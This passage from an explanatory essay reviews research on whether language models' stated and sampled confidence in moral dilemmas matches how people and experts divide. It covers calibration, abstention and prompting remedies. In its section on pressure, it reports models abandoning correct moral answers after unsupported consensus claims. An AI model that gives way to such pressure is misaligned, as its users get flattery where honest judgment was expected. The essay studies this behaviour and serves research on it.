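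The gap also depends on the sampling temperature. Russo and colleagues tested each model at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the average gap was smaller at 1 for every model. It fell from 0.34 to 0.25 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.41 to 0.29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a setting unrelated to ethics made the models look closer to human opinion. Mixing answers from several models gave the smallest gap, 0.22, which fits the idea that different models together capture more disagreement than any one of them.

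Some of the gap may come from the data. To stop models from recognizing the posts, the researchers had GPT-4o mini retell each one in neutral terms, and they kept only the 7% that it never identified as forum material. The models therefore read the retellings, whereas the commenters had judged the original posts. In a check, people who read the retellings and people who read the originals mostly gave the same answers about the main facts, but a lost detail could still change a close verdict. Commenters could also read one another's replies, and Chen and colleagues found that seeing votes changes some people's judgments.

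### A narrower range of values

Russo and colleagues also studied the reasons that people and models gave. They grouped 3,783 expressions of value into 60 categories, such as honesty and care. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

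Part of this difference is expected, since dozens of people wrote the comments on each dilemma, while each set of model replies came from a single model. But Machidon and colleagues found that different models also give similar reasons, so a doctor who consults three models about the dying woman may get three versions of the same argument.

A model that often mentions a value may not give it much weight. Models mentioned autonomy more than any other value on Reddit dilemmas, yet in ValuePrism it had little influence on the choices of several models. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and very different cases, but they are a reason not to infer a model's priorities from its explanations.

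To widen the range, Russo and colleagues developed a prompting method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. It has three steps:

1. Count how often people mention each of the 60 values in dilemmas on a given topic, such as family or money.
2. Draw a few values at random, so that common ones come up more often, and give each a weight. This is a value profile, and the method draws one for every human judgment of the dilemma.
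3. Ask the model to judge the dilemma with each profile in turn, and count the verdicts.

For the dying woman, one profile might stress honesty and autonomy and another might stress family harmony and care. If 60 of 100 profiles led to telling her, the method would predict a 60 to 40 split.

Profiling reduced the average gap from 22 points, the result for the mixed group of models, to 8. On divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The second improvement is less impressive than it looks, because coin tosses would also come close to matching people's answers on an evenly divided dilemma. But a coin would be about 45 points off where 95% of people agree, so it could not average 8 points over the whole set unless nearly every dilemma was contested. The profiles must have made the verdicts vary more on the dilemmas where people disagree.

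The gap fell from 24 points to 11 on 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values. These dilemmas still came from the same forum, so nobody knows whether profiles built from Reddit comments would predict a vote among physicians. Testing this would probably require collecting physicians' reasons first.

The method forecasts how people would divide but doesn't measure the model's own confidence. It also takes many replies to each question, so Russo and colleagues tried merging several profiles into a single answer. The 100 people who compared merged answers with ordinary ones found the merged answers more varied in perspective but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. People may not much mind hearing only one side, even when hearing others would help them decide.

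### Choosing who gets a kidney

Dickerson and colleagues tested whether models would decline to choose when given that option. They reused scenarios from earlier experiments in which people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. The human respondents were not specified as having medical training, so this is another comparison with the public.

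When they had to choose a patient, people chose the less popular one 17.3% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they could also flip a coin, people used that option fairly evenly across the scenarios, but the models used it in very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less than people did.

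The models might have avoided the coin flip because leaving a patient's life to chance can seem careless. The researchers therefore tested other options for declining to choose, including "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The models still rarely used them, although the wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In a separate set of transplant scenarios, models and people agreed when one patient was better on every count. In several scenarios where each patient had some advantage, most models consistently preferred the patient whom most people had not chosen. For example, models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, and people gave more to how long a patient had waited. If a model is equally firm in both kinds of scenario, its user cannot tell from its confidence when its choice differs from most people's.

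One person who answered the same question 60 times would also mostly repeat themselves, so comparing one model with a crowd may seem unfair. Dickerson and colleagues reply that many users would consult the same system, so its answers would add up to something like a policy. That is a good reason to worry about uniform advice, since if 1,000 families asked one model whether to tell a parent that they were dying, nearly all of them might get the same verdict on a question that would have divided 1,000 doctors. But this worry is about the effect of the advice, and it would apply even to a model that stated modest confidence every time.

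The study also gives a reason for caution in treating consistency as confidence. In one scenario, the two patients competing for a kidney differed only in whether they had one dependant or two. GPT-4o chose the patient with two dependants every time at a temperature of 1, but the other patient every time at temperatures of 0 and 2. A change in temperature alone should not reverse a unanimous verdict and then restore it, so something else about the runs probably differed too.

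Dickerson and colleagues then retrained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin. Before retraining, none of the models ever declined to choose. Afterward they often did, and they predicted people's decisions better. The accuracy of the most improved model, Qwen 3 14B, rose from 45% to 66% with the coin available. But more than 60% of the models' undecided answers came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models chose a patient in over 75% of the cases where the person had not. Some of these mismatches were unavoidable, since two people may react differently to the same pair of patients, but a user would still have little reason to infer anything from a model's coin flip.

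### Why the results differ

The studies used different measures of confidence and compared models with different groups.

| Study | Measure of confidence | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | Repeated sampling | 25 US physicians | No link with disagreement |
| Dillion and colleagues | Stated confidence | 727 US adults | Weak to moderate link |
| Dillion and colleagues | Predicted spread | 727 US adults | Moderate link |
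| Russo and colleagues | Repeated sampling | Reddit commenters | Models more decisive than people; link not tested |
| Dickerson and colleagues | Use of an undecided option | Members of the public | Option rarely used |

How confidence was measured probably explains most of the difference. Dillion and colleagues used the same models, scenarios and people throughout, and repeated sampling still did much worse than asking the models directly how people would respond. If a model gives its best answer every time, repeated sampling doesn't show whatever the model has learned about disagreement, but asking about its confidence or about other people can reveal some of it.

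*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used the probability that a model would choose each action, and its results were closer to those from repeated sampling. It reports that GPT models and the Claude 4.5 series gave extreme probabilities even where their preferences differed from most people's. People scored 0.6 on a measure of how often choices were close to an even split, while these models scored 0.2 or less. Two other models scored between 0.5 and 0.65, so extreme probabilities are not inevitable. But a model can be as undecided as people overall and still be undecided about different questions than people are, as the retrained kidney models were.

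The comparison group may matter too. Models learn from a great deal of text in which ordinary people argue about everyday behaviour. Their training text probably includes far less about how physicians disagree over treating a premature baby, so even their stated confidence might not track agreement on a medical panel. The ValuePrism cases were also harder on average, because the researchers designed each one to be balanced. A set that includes plainly good and plainly bad acts gives a model easier distinctions to make.

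Someone could separate these explanations by asking models for their stated confidence and a predicted split on the ValuePrism cases, for which the physicians' votes are public. With 50 cases, the test would detect a true correlation as strong as GPT-5's −0.44 about nine times in ten. A clear correlation would show that the choice of measure was the main problem. Otherwise, the likelier explanation would be the gap between the public and physicians, or between easy and hard cases. It would be best to run the test soon, before new models train on the published votes.

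### No test against ethicists

Searches of preprints and the medical literature found no study comparing models' stated confidence with the votes of a panel of ethicists. Dillion and colleagues believe their study was the first to test whether models' confidence in moral judgments tracks agreement with people, expert or not.

Other researchers have collected some of the data needed to compare models' confidence with expert agreement. Mitsuyama and colleagues recorded five models' confidence on 60 cases in medical ethics but had no expert panel. Dasdan and colleagues also had no panel, and they found little variation in confidence. Mugu and colleagues had a panel of physicians but did not compare its votes with models' confidence. Their results still show why a panel is useful. Before the researchers rewrote the prompts, the three models agreed substantially with one another (a kappa of 0.73),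 but each model's agreement with the physicians' consensus was only between 0 and 0.32.

Showing that a model's confidence tracks agreement among the public doesn't show that it tracks agreement among ethicists, because the two groups may divide over different questions. Suppose nearly all ethicists thought the dying woman should be told, while the public split evenly. A model whose confidence followed public opinion would sound unsure despite the ethicists' agreement. If the public overwhelmingly favoured telling her and the ethicists were divided, the same model would sound sure, giving the doctor no reason to look for opposing arguments.

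## Finding and correcting misleading confidence

Researchers can find several faults in a model's confidence without an expert panel. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a doctor should tell a woman she is dying, then changes its answer because her son claims that all good doctors would stay silent. Whichever answer is right, the 90% was a poor guide to how stable the model's answer was.

| Fault | How it shows | What researchers have tried |
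|---|---|---|
| Giving way under pressure | The answer changes when someone disagrees without offering a reason | Telling the model to judge independently, or to reason first |
| Depending on wording | The answer changes when someone retells the same case | Averaging over several versions of the question |
| Uniform confidence | Confidence is about the same on settled and contested questions | Adding randomness, or training on people's votes |
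| A firm verdict on a divided question | The model's probabilities are far from the likely vote | Withholding the verdict |

### Giving way under pressure

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions with two possible answers each. They asked each question on its own, then again after a note that backed one of the answers without giving a reason. The strongest notes claimed that leading experts considered it the only correct answer, or that nearly everyone had chosen it.

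The researchers calculated two rates. The harmful compliance rate is the share of right answers that a model abandons when the note supports the wrong one. The beneficial compliance rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the note supports the right one. The *compliance asymmetry* is the beneficial rate divided by the harmful rate. It is above 1 if a model follows good advice more often than bad.

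| Average over nine models, strongest notes | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Compliance asymmetry (average of the models' ratios) | 1.58 | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can distinguish good pressure from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones. The moral result has a simpler explanation. The "right" moral answers were labels from a dataset called ETHICS, and the models matched those labels only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, its "right" and "wrong" answers are a random split of the same set. The note contradicts the model's first answer in both groups, so the model should give way equally often in each, and the ratio of the two rates should be close to 1, however good its moral judgment is.

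The low scores are surprising because ETHICS is supposed to contain clear-cut cases. They may be due to a problem with how the researchers turned those cases into two-option questions.

This objection doesn't affect how often the models reversed their answers. A note without any argument led to reversals of more than a third of their moral answers on average, from 10% for Llama 3.1 70B to 68% for GPT-4o mini.

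For seven of the models, Kim and Flanigan also compared these reversals with the probability of the first token of the model's original answer.

| Probability of the original answer | Right factual answers abandoned | Right moral answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 57.7% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 45.3% | 39.9% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 39.5% | 46.8% |
| Above 0.9 | 19.3% | 41.2% |

The models kept confident answers more often than less confident ones on factual questions, but not on moral questions, where they abandoned 41.2% of answers that had a probability above 0.9. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference between the two kinds of question at high confidence could be chance (p = 0.078). It also pools the models, so a single model that is always confident and easily swayed would add many reversals to the bottom row, even if its confidence had nothing to do with which answers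 it abandons. The figures are for token probabilities, and answers with a stated confidence of 90% might be abandoned less or more often.

Changing an answer is sometimes reasonable. If leading experts really agreed that the doctor should stay silent, a model that was 90% sure of the opposite would have some reason to reconsider. But the models in this study had no evidence that the notes were true.

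Kim and Flanigan tried two remedies, and models gave up more of their right moral answers under both. When asked to reason for a sentence or two before answering, the models gave up 50.7% of them, up from 37.1%, and corrected 51.0% of their wrong ones. When GPT-4o could reason at length, it gave up 56% of its right moral answers after a note that cited experts, compared with 10% when it answered directly.

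A sample of 500 explanations from cases where a note had misled a model suggests why. In 82% of the moral cases, the model had worked the note's claim into its own reasoning, compared with 63% of the factual ones. In the factual cases, the model more often reasoned to the right answer but then gave the note's answer.

The other remedy was an instruction not to conform to outside consensus unless the evidence supported it. The models then abandoned only 16.3% of right moral answers, but they also corrected only 17.2% of wrong ones. The instruction could help when an insistent relative presses the doctor's model for a different answer, but it could also make the model less likely to accept a true report that experts are divided.

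A more useful test would compare how much an unsupported claim and a relevant fact each change confidence. The son might say that every doctor he knows would stay silent, or that his mother told him last month that she wanted no bad news. A good adviser's confidence should change only slightly after the first statement and a lot after the second.

### Changes in wording and context

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made small edits to Reddit dilemmas, but these had no clear effect, because the models changed about as many verdicts (4 to 13%) when asked the same question again. Retelling a dilemma from another point of view changed far more verdicts, even though two reviewers who checked 100 of the altered dilemmas found the central conflict unchanged in all of them.

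The researchers also tested single sentences that made the narrator look better or worse, which changed 10.8% of verdicts. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink tea with caffeine, which often made her anxious. The original post ended with him asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his question with a claim that he had done nothing wrong, those three switched to blaming him. The new sentence showed his attitude, which might matter morally, but added nothing about what he had done.

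Reasoning models sometimes recheck a conclusion before they answer. When one model did this on a dilemma, other models did it on the same dilemma 85% of the time. When models rechecked their conclusions under all three prompt formats, their verdicts agreed across formats in 38% of cases, compared with 76% when they rechecked under none. Rechecking may therefore help researchers find close cases, although these are not necessarily the cases that divide experts.

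*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* examines changes that could reasonably affect a verdict. Its dataset has 302 difficult scenarios in which a person can break a moral rule, each with up to three variations. One variation spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, another describes the victim's suffering vividly, and a third replaces a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Across 22 models, most variations made a verdict in favor of breaking the rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely.

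People's answers also shifted in a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. The shift was about 12 points when the victim was someone close, 11 when the description was vivid, and 8 when the benefits were explicit, whereas most models shifted furthest when the benefits were explicit. Agreeing with people on the original scenarios didn't guarantee that a model's answers would shift in similar ways. One small model agreed with people on only 35% of the original scenarios, but its shifts after the vivid descriptions had a correlation of 0.61 with theirs, the highest among the six models compared.

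Such shifts can distort a test of confidence even when they are not faults. Suppose a model recommends silence in the dying woman's case 10% of the time, and adding a vivid description of her peaceful days raises this to 20%. Its decision entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.72 bits, so it looks much less sure, even if the description would not have changed any expert's vote. The panel and the model should therefore read exactly the same text.

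The context study averaged over several forms of each question to reduce the effect of layout, as Scherrer and colleagues had done. It used 60 answers for each version of a scenario. The same approach works for stated confidence. If six forms of the question about the dying woman give 90%, 85%, 60%, 80%, 55% and 80% for telling her, the average is 75%.

The range from 55% to 90% also matters, because the doctor will probably ask only once and could get any of these figures. Averaging can't remove a bias that affects every form of the question, and it makes sense only if all the forms describe the same case, so a version in which the woman has asked for the truth should get its own figure.

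The researchers also changed how strongly Llama 3.1 8B responds to context. They measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between scenarios with and without an added context. Subtracting that difference while the model answered could cancel the shift caused by the context, and adding it made the shift larger. Scores on general tests fell by 1 to 3 points. Someone still has to decide how much a vivid description should affect the answer.

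### Adding randomness to an overconfident model

Some models are about equally confident on every kind of moral question. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models, which researchers can run and alter, in *Dropouts in Confidence*. The scenarios followed the Moral Machine, an experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The scenarios varied along nine moral dimensions, such as the number of people in danger, their ages, and whether the car had to swerve.

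The researchers read the probabilities that each model gave to "Case 1" and "Case 2". They defined confidence as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the larger probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.64, and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.04.

Confidence varied more between models than between moral dimensions. Most Gemma models were very confident whatever the scenario, while Llama models tended to be less confident. People strongly preferred to save the larger group but had no such clear preference about whether the car should swerve, yet most models were about equally confident on both.

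To make the models less certain, Kwon and colleagues randomly switched off 5% or 10% of the attention weights while the models were answering, a technique called dropout. Attention weights control how much each word influences the processing of the others.

They then compared the models with people by measuring, for each of the nine dimensions, how much a feature, such as being young, changed the chance of being spared. The alignment score is the distance between a model's nine figures and people's, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A lower score means a closer match.

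With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people, seven moved further away and one stayed the same. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 0.70 to 0.55, and Qwen3 1.7B improved most, from 1.81 to 1.30. Qwen2.5 14B got worse, from 0.96 to 1.07.

The randomness that dropout adds would improve the models' uncertainty only if it made them less sure in the right cases, and the results give little sign that it did. Kwon and colleagues split the total entropy of a model's answers into two parts. The average entropy within scenarios measures how undecided the model is about single cases, and the mutual information measures how much its answers differ between scenarios. Dropout raised the mutual information but left the average entropy within scenarios almost unchanged.

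| | Chance of "Case 1" in scenario 1 | Chance of "Case 1" in scenario 2 | Average entropy within scenarios (bits) | Total entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| With dropout | 90% | 10% | 0.47 | 1.00 |

The invented model is as decisive about each scenario as before. Its total entropy is higher only because it no longer favours "Case 1" every time. Dropout may have helped some of the real models by weakening a similar tendency to choose one option regardless of the scenario.

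The alignment score can also improve without the model getting any better at telling which questions are contested. Suppose people are 50 percentage points more likely to spare a group if it is the larger one, and 5 points more likely to spare it if the car can do so by staying on course. For a model, both differences are 90 points, so its distance from people on these two dimensions is √(0.40² + 0.85²), or 0.94. If noise halves both of the model's figures to 45 points, the distance falls to 0.40. The model is now much closer to people, but it still treats a strong human preference and a weak one alike.

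A better test would check, with and without dropout, whether the model's uncertainty about each scenario matches how evenly people divided on it. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that dropout worsened the match on some dimensions, such as age and species, and that more variable answers are risky when the stakes are high. They would prefer models to learn uncertainty about moral questions from their training data. Advice that varied with which connections were randomly switched off would also be of little use to the dying woman's doctor.

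### Training on people's votes

*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to teach models this kind of uncertainty. The researchers retrained three small models on two sets of human judgments. In one set, Reddit users had judged the behaviour described in a post, and in the other, crowd workers had chosen the less ethical of two actions.

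The table shows the models' cross-entropy on questions held back from training. Cross-entropy is higher when a model gives low probability to answers people chose, so lower is better.

| Model | Pairs of actions, before | Pairs of actions, after | Reddit posts, before | Reddit posts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
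| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

Every score improved, but a model that always gave both answers 50% would score 0.693, assuming the usual natural logarithms. On the pairs of actions, Zephyr and Mistral were still slightly worse than that after training, and Llama was only slightly better. Much of the improvement on those pairs could have come from the models becoming less confident about everything. Llama's result on the Reddit posts is more convincing, since 0.601 is well below 0.693.

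A second score, which compares whole distributions of votes, improved by 24 to 32% on the Reddit posts. But BERT and RoBERTa, older models that other researchers had trained for the same task, still had better cross-entropy.

Today's leading models would probably learn more from such training, but it would require suitable votes. The 50 ValuePrism cases are too few to train a model and then test it on new cases. Votes from the public are easier to collect, but a model trained on them may not learn how physicians' votes split.

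Training on votes can also turn a model's probability into a forecast of votes, which the doctor can no longer read as a credence.

### Withholding a verdict

A model could also give no verdict when people are likely to be divided. The method that Khurana and colleagues developed has three steps:

1. A model trained on majority labels gives a probability for each possible answer.
2. A second system, trained on individual votes or vote shares, estimates how a crowd would divide.
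3. If the two sets of probabilities are far apart, the model withholds its answer.

If the crowd estimate for the dying woman's case is 60% for telling, a model that gives 97% is 37 points away and would probably withhold its answer. A model that gives 62% would answer, even though the crowd is divided, because the method mainly checks whether the model agrees with the crowd. To catch such cases, Khurana and colleagues also tried adding the entropy of the model's own probabilities to this distance.

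They tested the method on two language tasks. One used sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, each labeled by 100 people. To keep accuracy at 90%, the model could answer only 8% of the questions when it relied on its own confidence, but 36% when it used the crowd estimate and the added entropy. This test had only 312 items. The other task used hate speech data with only a few labels per post. There, the method did no better than simpler methods on the original data, but it did better on posts from other datasets.

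Neither task involved moral dilemmas, where withholding answers is also harder to score. A model that never gave a verdict would never be overconfident, but it would be useless. Researchers should therefore count both how often a model gives firm verdicts on contested questions and how often it withholds them on settled ones. A model that withholds 80 of 100 verdicts on contested questions and five of 100 on settled ones is distinguishing between them, while one that withholds 80 of each is hedging whether or not the question is settled.

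Even when a model has good reason to withhold a verdict, it can still tell the doctor what to ask the woman and why experts disagree. He needs that information and wouldn't get it from a bare refusal.

### What to tell the user

A model can report its own credence, its estimate of how experts would divide, or both. Giving only the credence is shorter, but the daughter may mistake it for the share of experts who agree. If she sees only the expert split, she learns that qualified people disagree but not how the model weighs the reasons. It's usually best to give both figures on a contested question and explain what each one measures, though a second figure adds little when the question is settled.

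The length and wording of an answer also affect how people understand it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were factual, so the researchers could check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

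People also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. After reading the models' ordinary explanations, they rated a right answer above a wrong one only 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, but the explanations didn't convey this information.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and varied in length. People trusted the answers more when the phrase was more confident, as they should. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

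When the researchers looked only at explanations whose opening phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's trust was closer to the models' real accuracy, but their own answers were no more accurate. All three models are now old, and people may read moral advice differently. Still, a long and fair-minded discussion of the dying woman's case could make readers trust its verdict more than they should, so a model should state its uncertainty early and briefly.

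Experts' certainty can also influence readers. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants who saw only how certain Reddit users on each side had sounded changed sides or lost confidence in 10.6% of their judgments, twice the control group's rate. They did so in 18.5% of judgments when their own side sounded less certain than the other, and in 5.3% when their side sounded at least as certain.

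Other participants saw both the votes and each side's certainty. Those in the majority changed sides or lost confidence in 4.0% of judgments when their own side was at least as certain as the other, and in 11.7% when it was less certain. Support from confident people can therefore help someone resist pressure to change a judgment, whether that judgment is sound or mistaken.

The 25 experts only voted, so if a model told the daughter that most of them "firmly believe" her mother should know, it would be inventing evidence that could influence her.

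### A good answer to the doctor

Suppose the doctor describes the case and asks the model what to do and how sure it is. A good reply could read:

> I would first ask her how much she wants to know about her illness, and whether she would rather hear it herself or leave it to her children. If she wants to know, I'm about 95% sure you should tell her, and if she prefers to leave it to her children, I'm equally sure you should respect that. On what you've told me so far, I lean toward telling her, at about 70%. I'd guess, though not from a survey, that 60 out of 100 physicians, ethics consultants and moral philosophers would tell her on these facts. Those who would tell her stress her claim to know about her own life, while those who would not stress the peace she might lose and her family's wish to protect her. I'd also suggest checking the rules where you work. The American Medical Association's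 code opposes withholding information from a patient without her knowledge or consent, except in emergencies, but in some countries families usually decide.

The reply begins with the question that could settle much of the disagreement. It also has separate explanations of the 70% and the 60 out of 100, so the doctor and the daughter don't have to guess what either number means.

The model's figures should be consistent with each other. If it gives 95% for telling a woman who wants to know and 5% for telling one who does not, an overall figure of 70% implies about a 72% chance that she wants to know, because 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05 ≈ 0.70. A researcher can ask the model in a separate conversation how likely she is to want to know. If it answers 40%, the figures are inconsistent, and at least one of them is not a real credence.

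A reply in this form can still give inaccurate figures. A model that predicts a 60 to 40 split on every moral question could write the same reply about a doctor who hides a diagnosis to sell a useless treatment. Researchers would still have to check the predicted splits against real votes.

If the son then objects that all good doctors would stay silent, the model should ask for his reasons and keep its figures roughly the same. If he says that his mother has asked not to hear bad news, the model should lower its 70% sharply and suggest that the doctor confirm this with her.

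### What developers ask of their models

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The new version has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under these values, models should be open about what they do and don't know and help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The sample reply is meant to do both by separating estimates from known facts and leaving the decision to the doctor and his patient.

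Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that, under the Spec, models should also approach questions objectively. A user may openly ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not adopt one merely because the user seems to want it. The son could ask for the best case for silence and get it. But if he only sounds as if he hopes for that answer, the model's confidence should stay at 70%.

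In an example about comparing job offers, the model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, as long as it states its assumptions and lets the person correct them. The same approach would suit the dying woman's case, where much depends on what the adviser assumes she wants.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude is also a written set of principles, but it puts more emphasis on character. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's focus on character and virtue with OpenAI's values, which he describes as rules of action. He thinks the October update widened the difference.

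On a contested moral question, researchers can more easily check a single reply against a rule such as "say what you don't know" than against a standard of good character. Relying on character leaves more to the model's judgment, which may help in cases that the people writing rules didn't foresee, but researchers would need many replies to see whether that judgment is sound. Neither approach guarantees that a model's confidence is accurate, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully follow the Spec.

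### Deference and present opinion

Some of these remedies bring models closer to what people already think. A critic could object that a model trained to match how experts are divided learns to defer to them instead of weighing reasons, and that it preserves today's opinions after better arguments have appeared. Kwon and colleagues ask whether designers should want models that reproduce human moral judgment or improve on it.

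This is a strong objection to training a model's credence to match the split among experts. A model trained on the physicians' consensus of 1961 would have given only about 10% credence to the view that the dying woman should be told. If arguments for telling her had raised that figure, more training on the same votes would have pushed it back toward 10%, however good the arguments were.

The objection is much weaker against a model that reports the split among experts separately from its own confidence. In 1961, such a model could have predicted that ten out of 100 physicians would tell her, and given a 70% probability that those ten were right. The doctor would have learned what his colleagues thought and that there was a serious case against their view.

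Training a model to predict votes might still affect its credence. Researchers could test for this by giving the model the 15 to 10 vote and then adding that the woman has told a nurse she wants to know everything. The experts voted without knowing this, so their vote should no longer limit the model's confidence. If the model is still 60% confident that she should be told, it is probably copying the vote.

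Reporting a split can also change opinion, even if the model doesn't adopt the majority view. When Chen and colleagues showed people only the votes, those in the minority changed sides or lost confidence in 27.3% of their judgments, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. If millions of people saw the same expert split, many who disagreed with the majority might drop their objections without hearing any arguments. Later surveys would then show more agreement, partly because of the earlier reports. Giving each side's main reasons along with the numbers should reduce this risk, because readers could then weigh the reasons as well as the size of the majority.

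Developers can also revise what they teach a model as opinions change. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. To keep a model up to date on where experts disagree, developers would need to poll expert panels again every few years and tell users which group was polled and when. A doctor who read that 90% of physicians in a 1961 survey favoured withholding a cancer diagnosis would have good reason to look for a newer survey.
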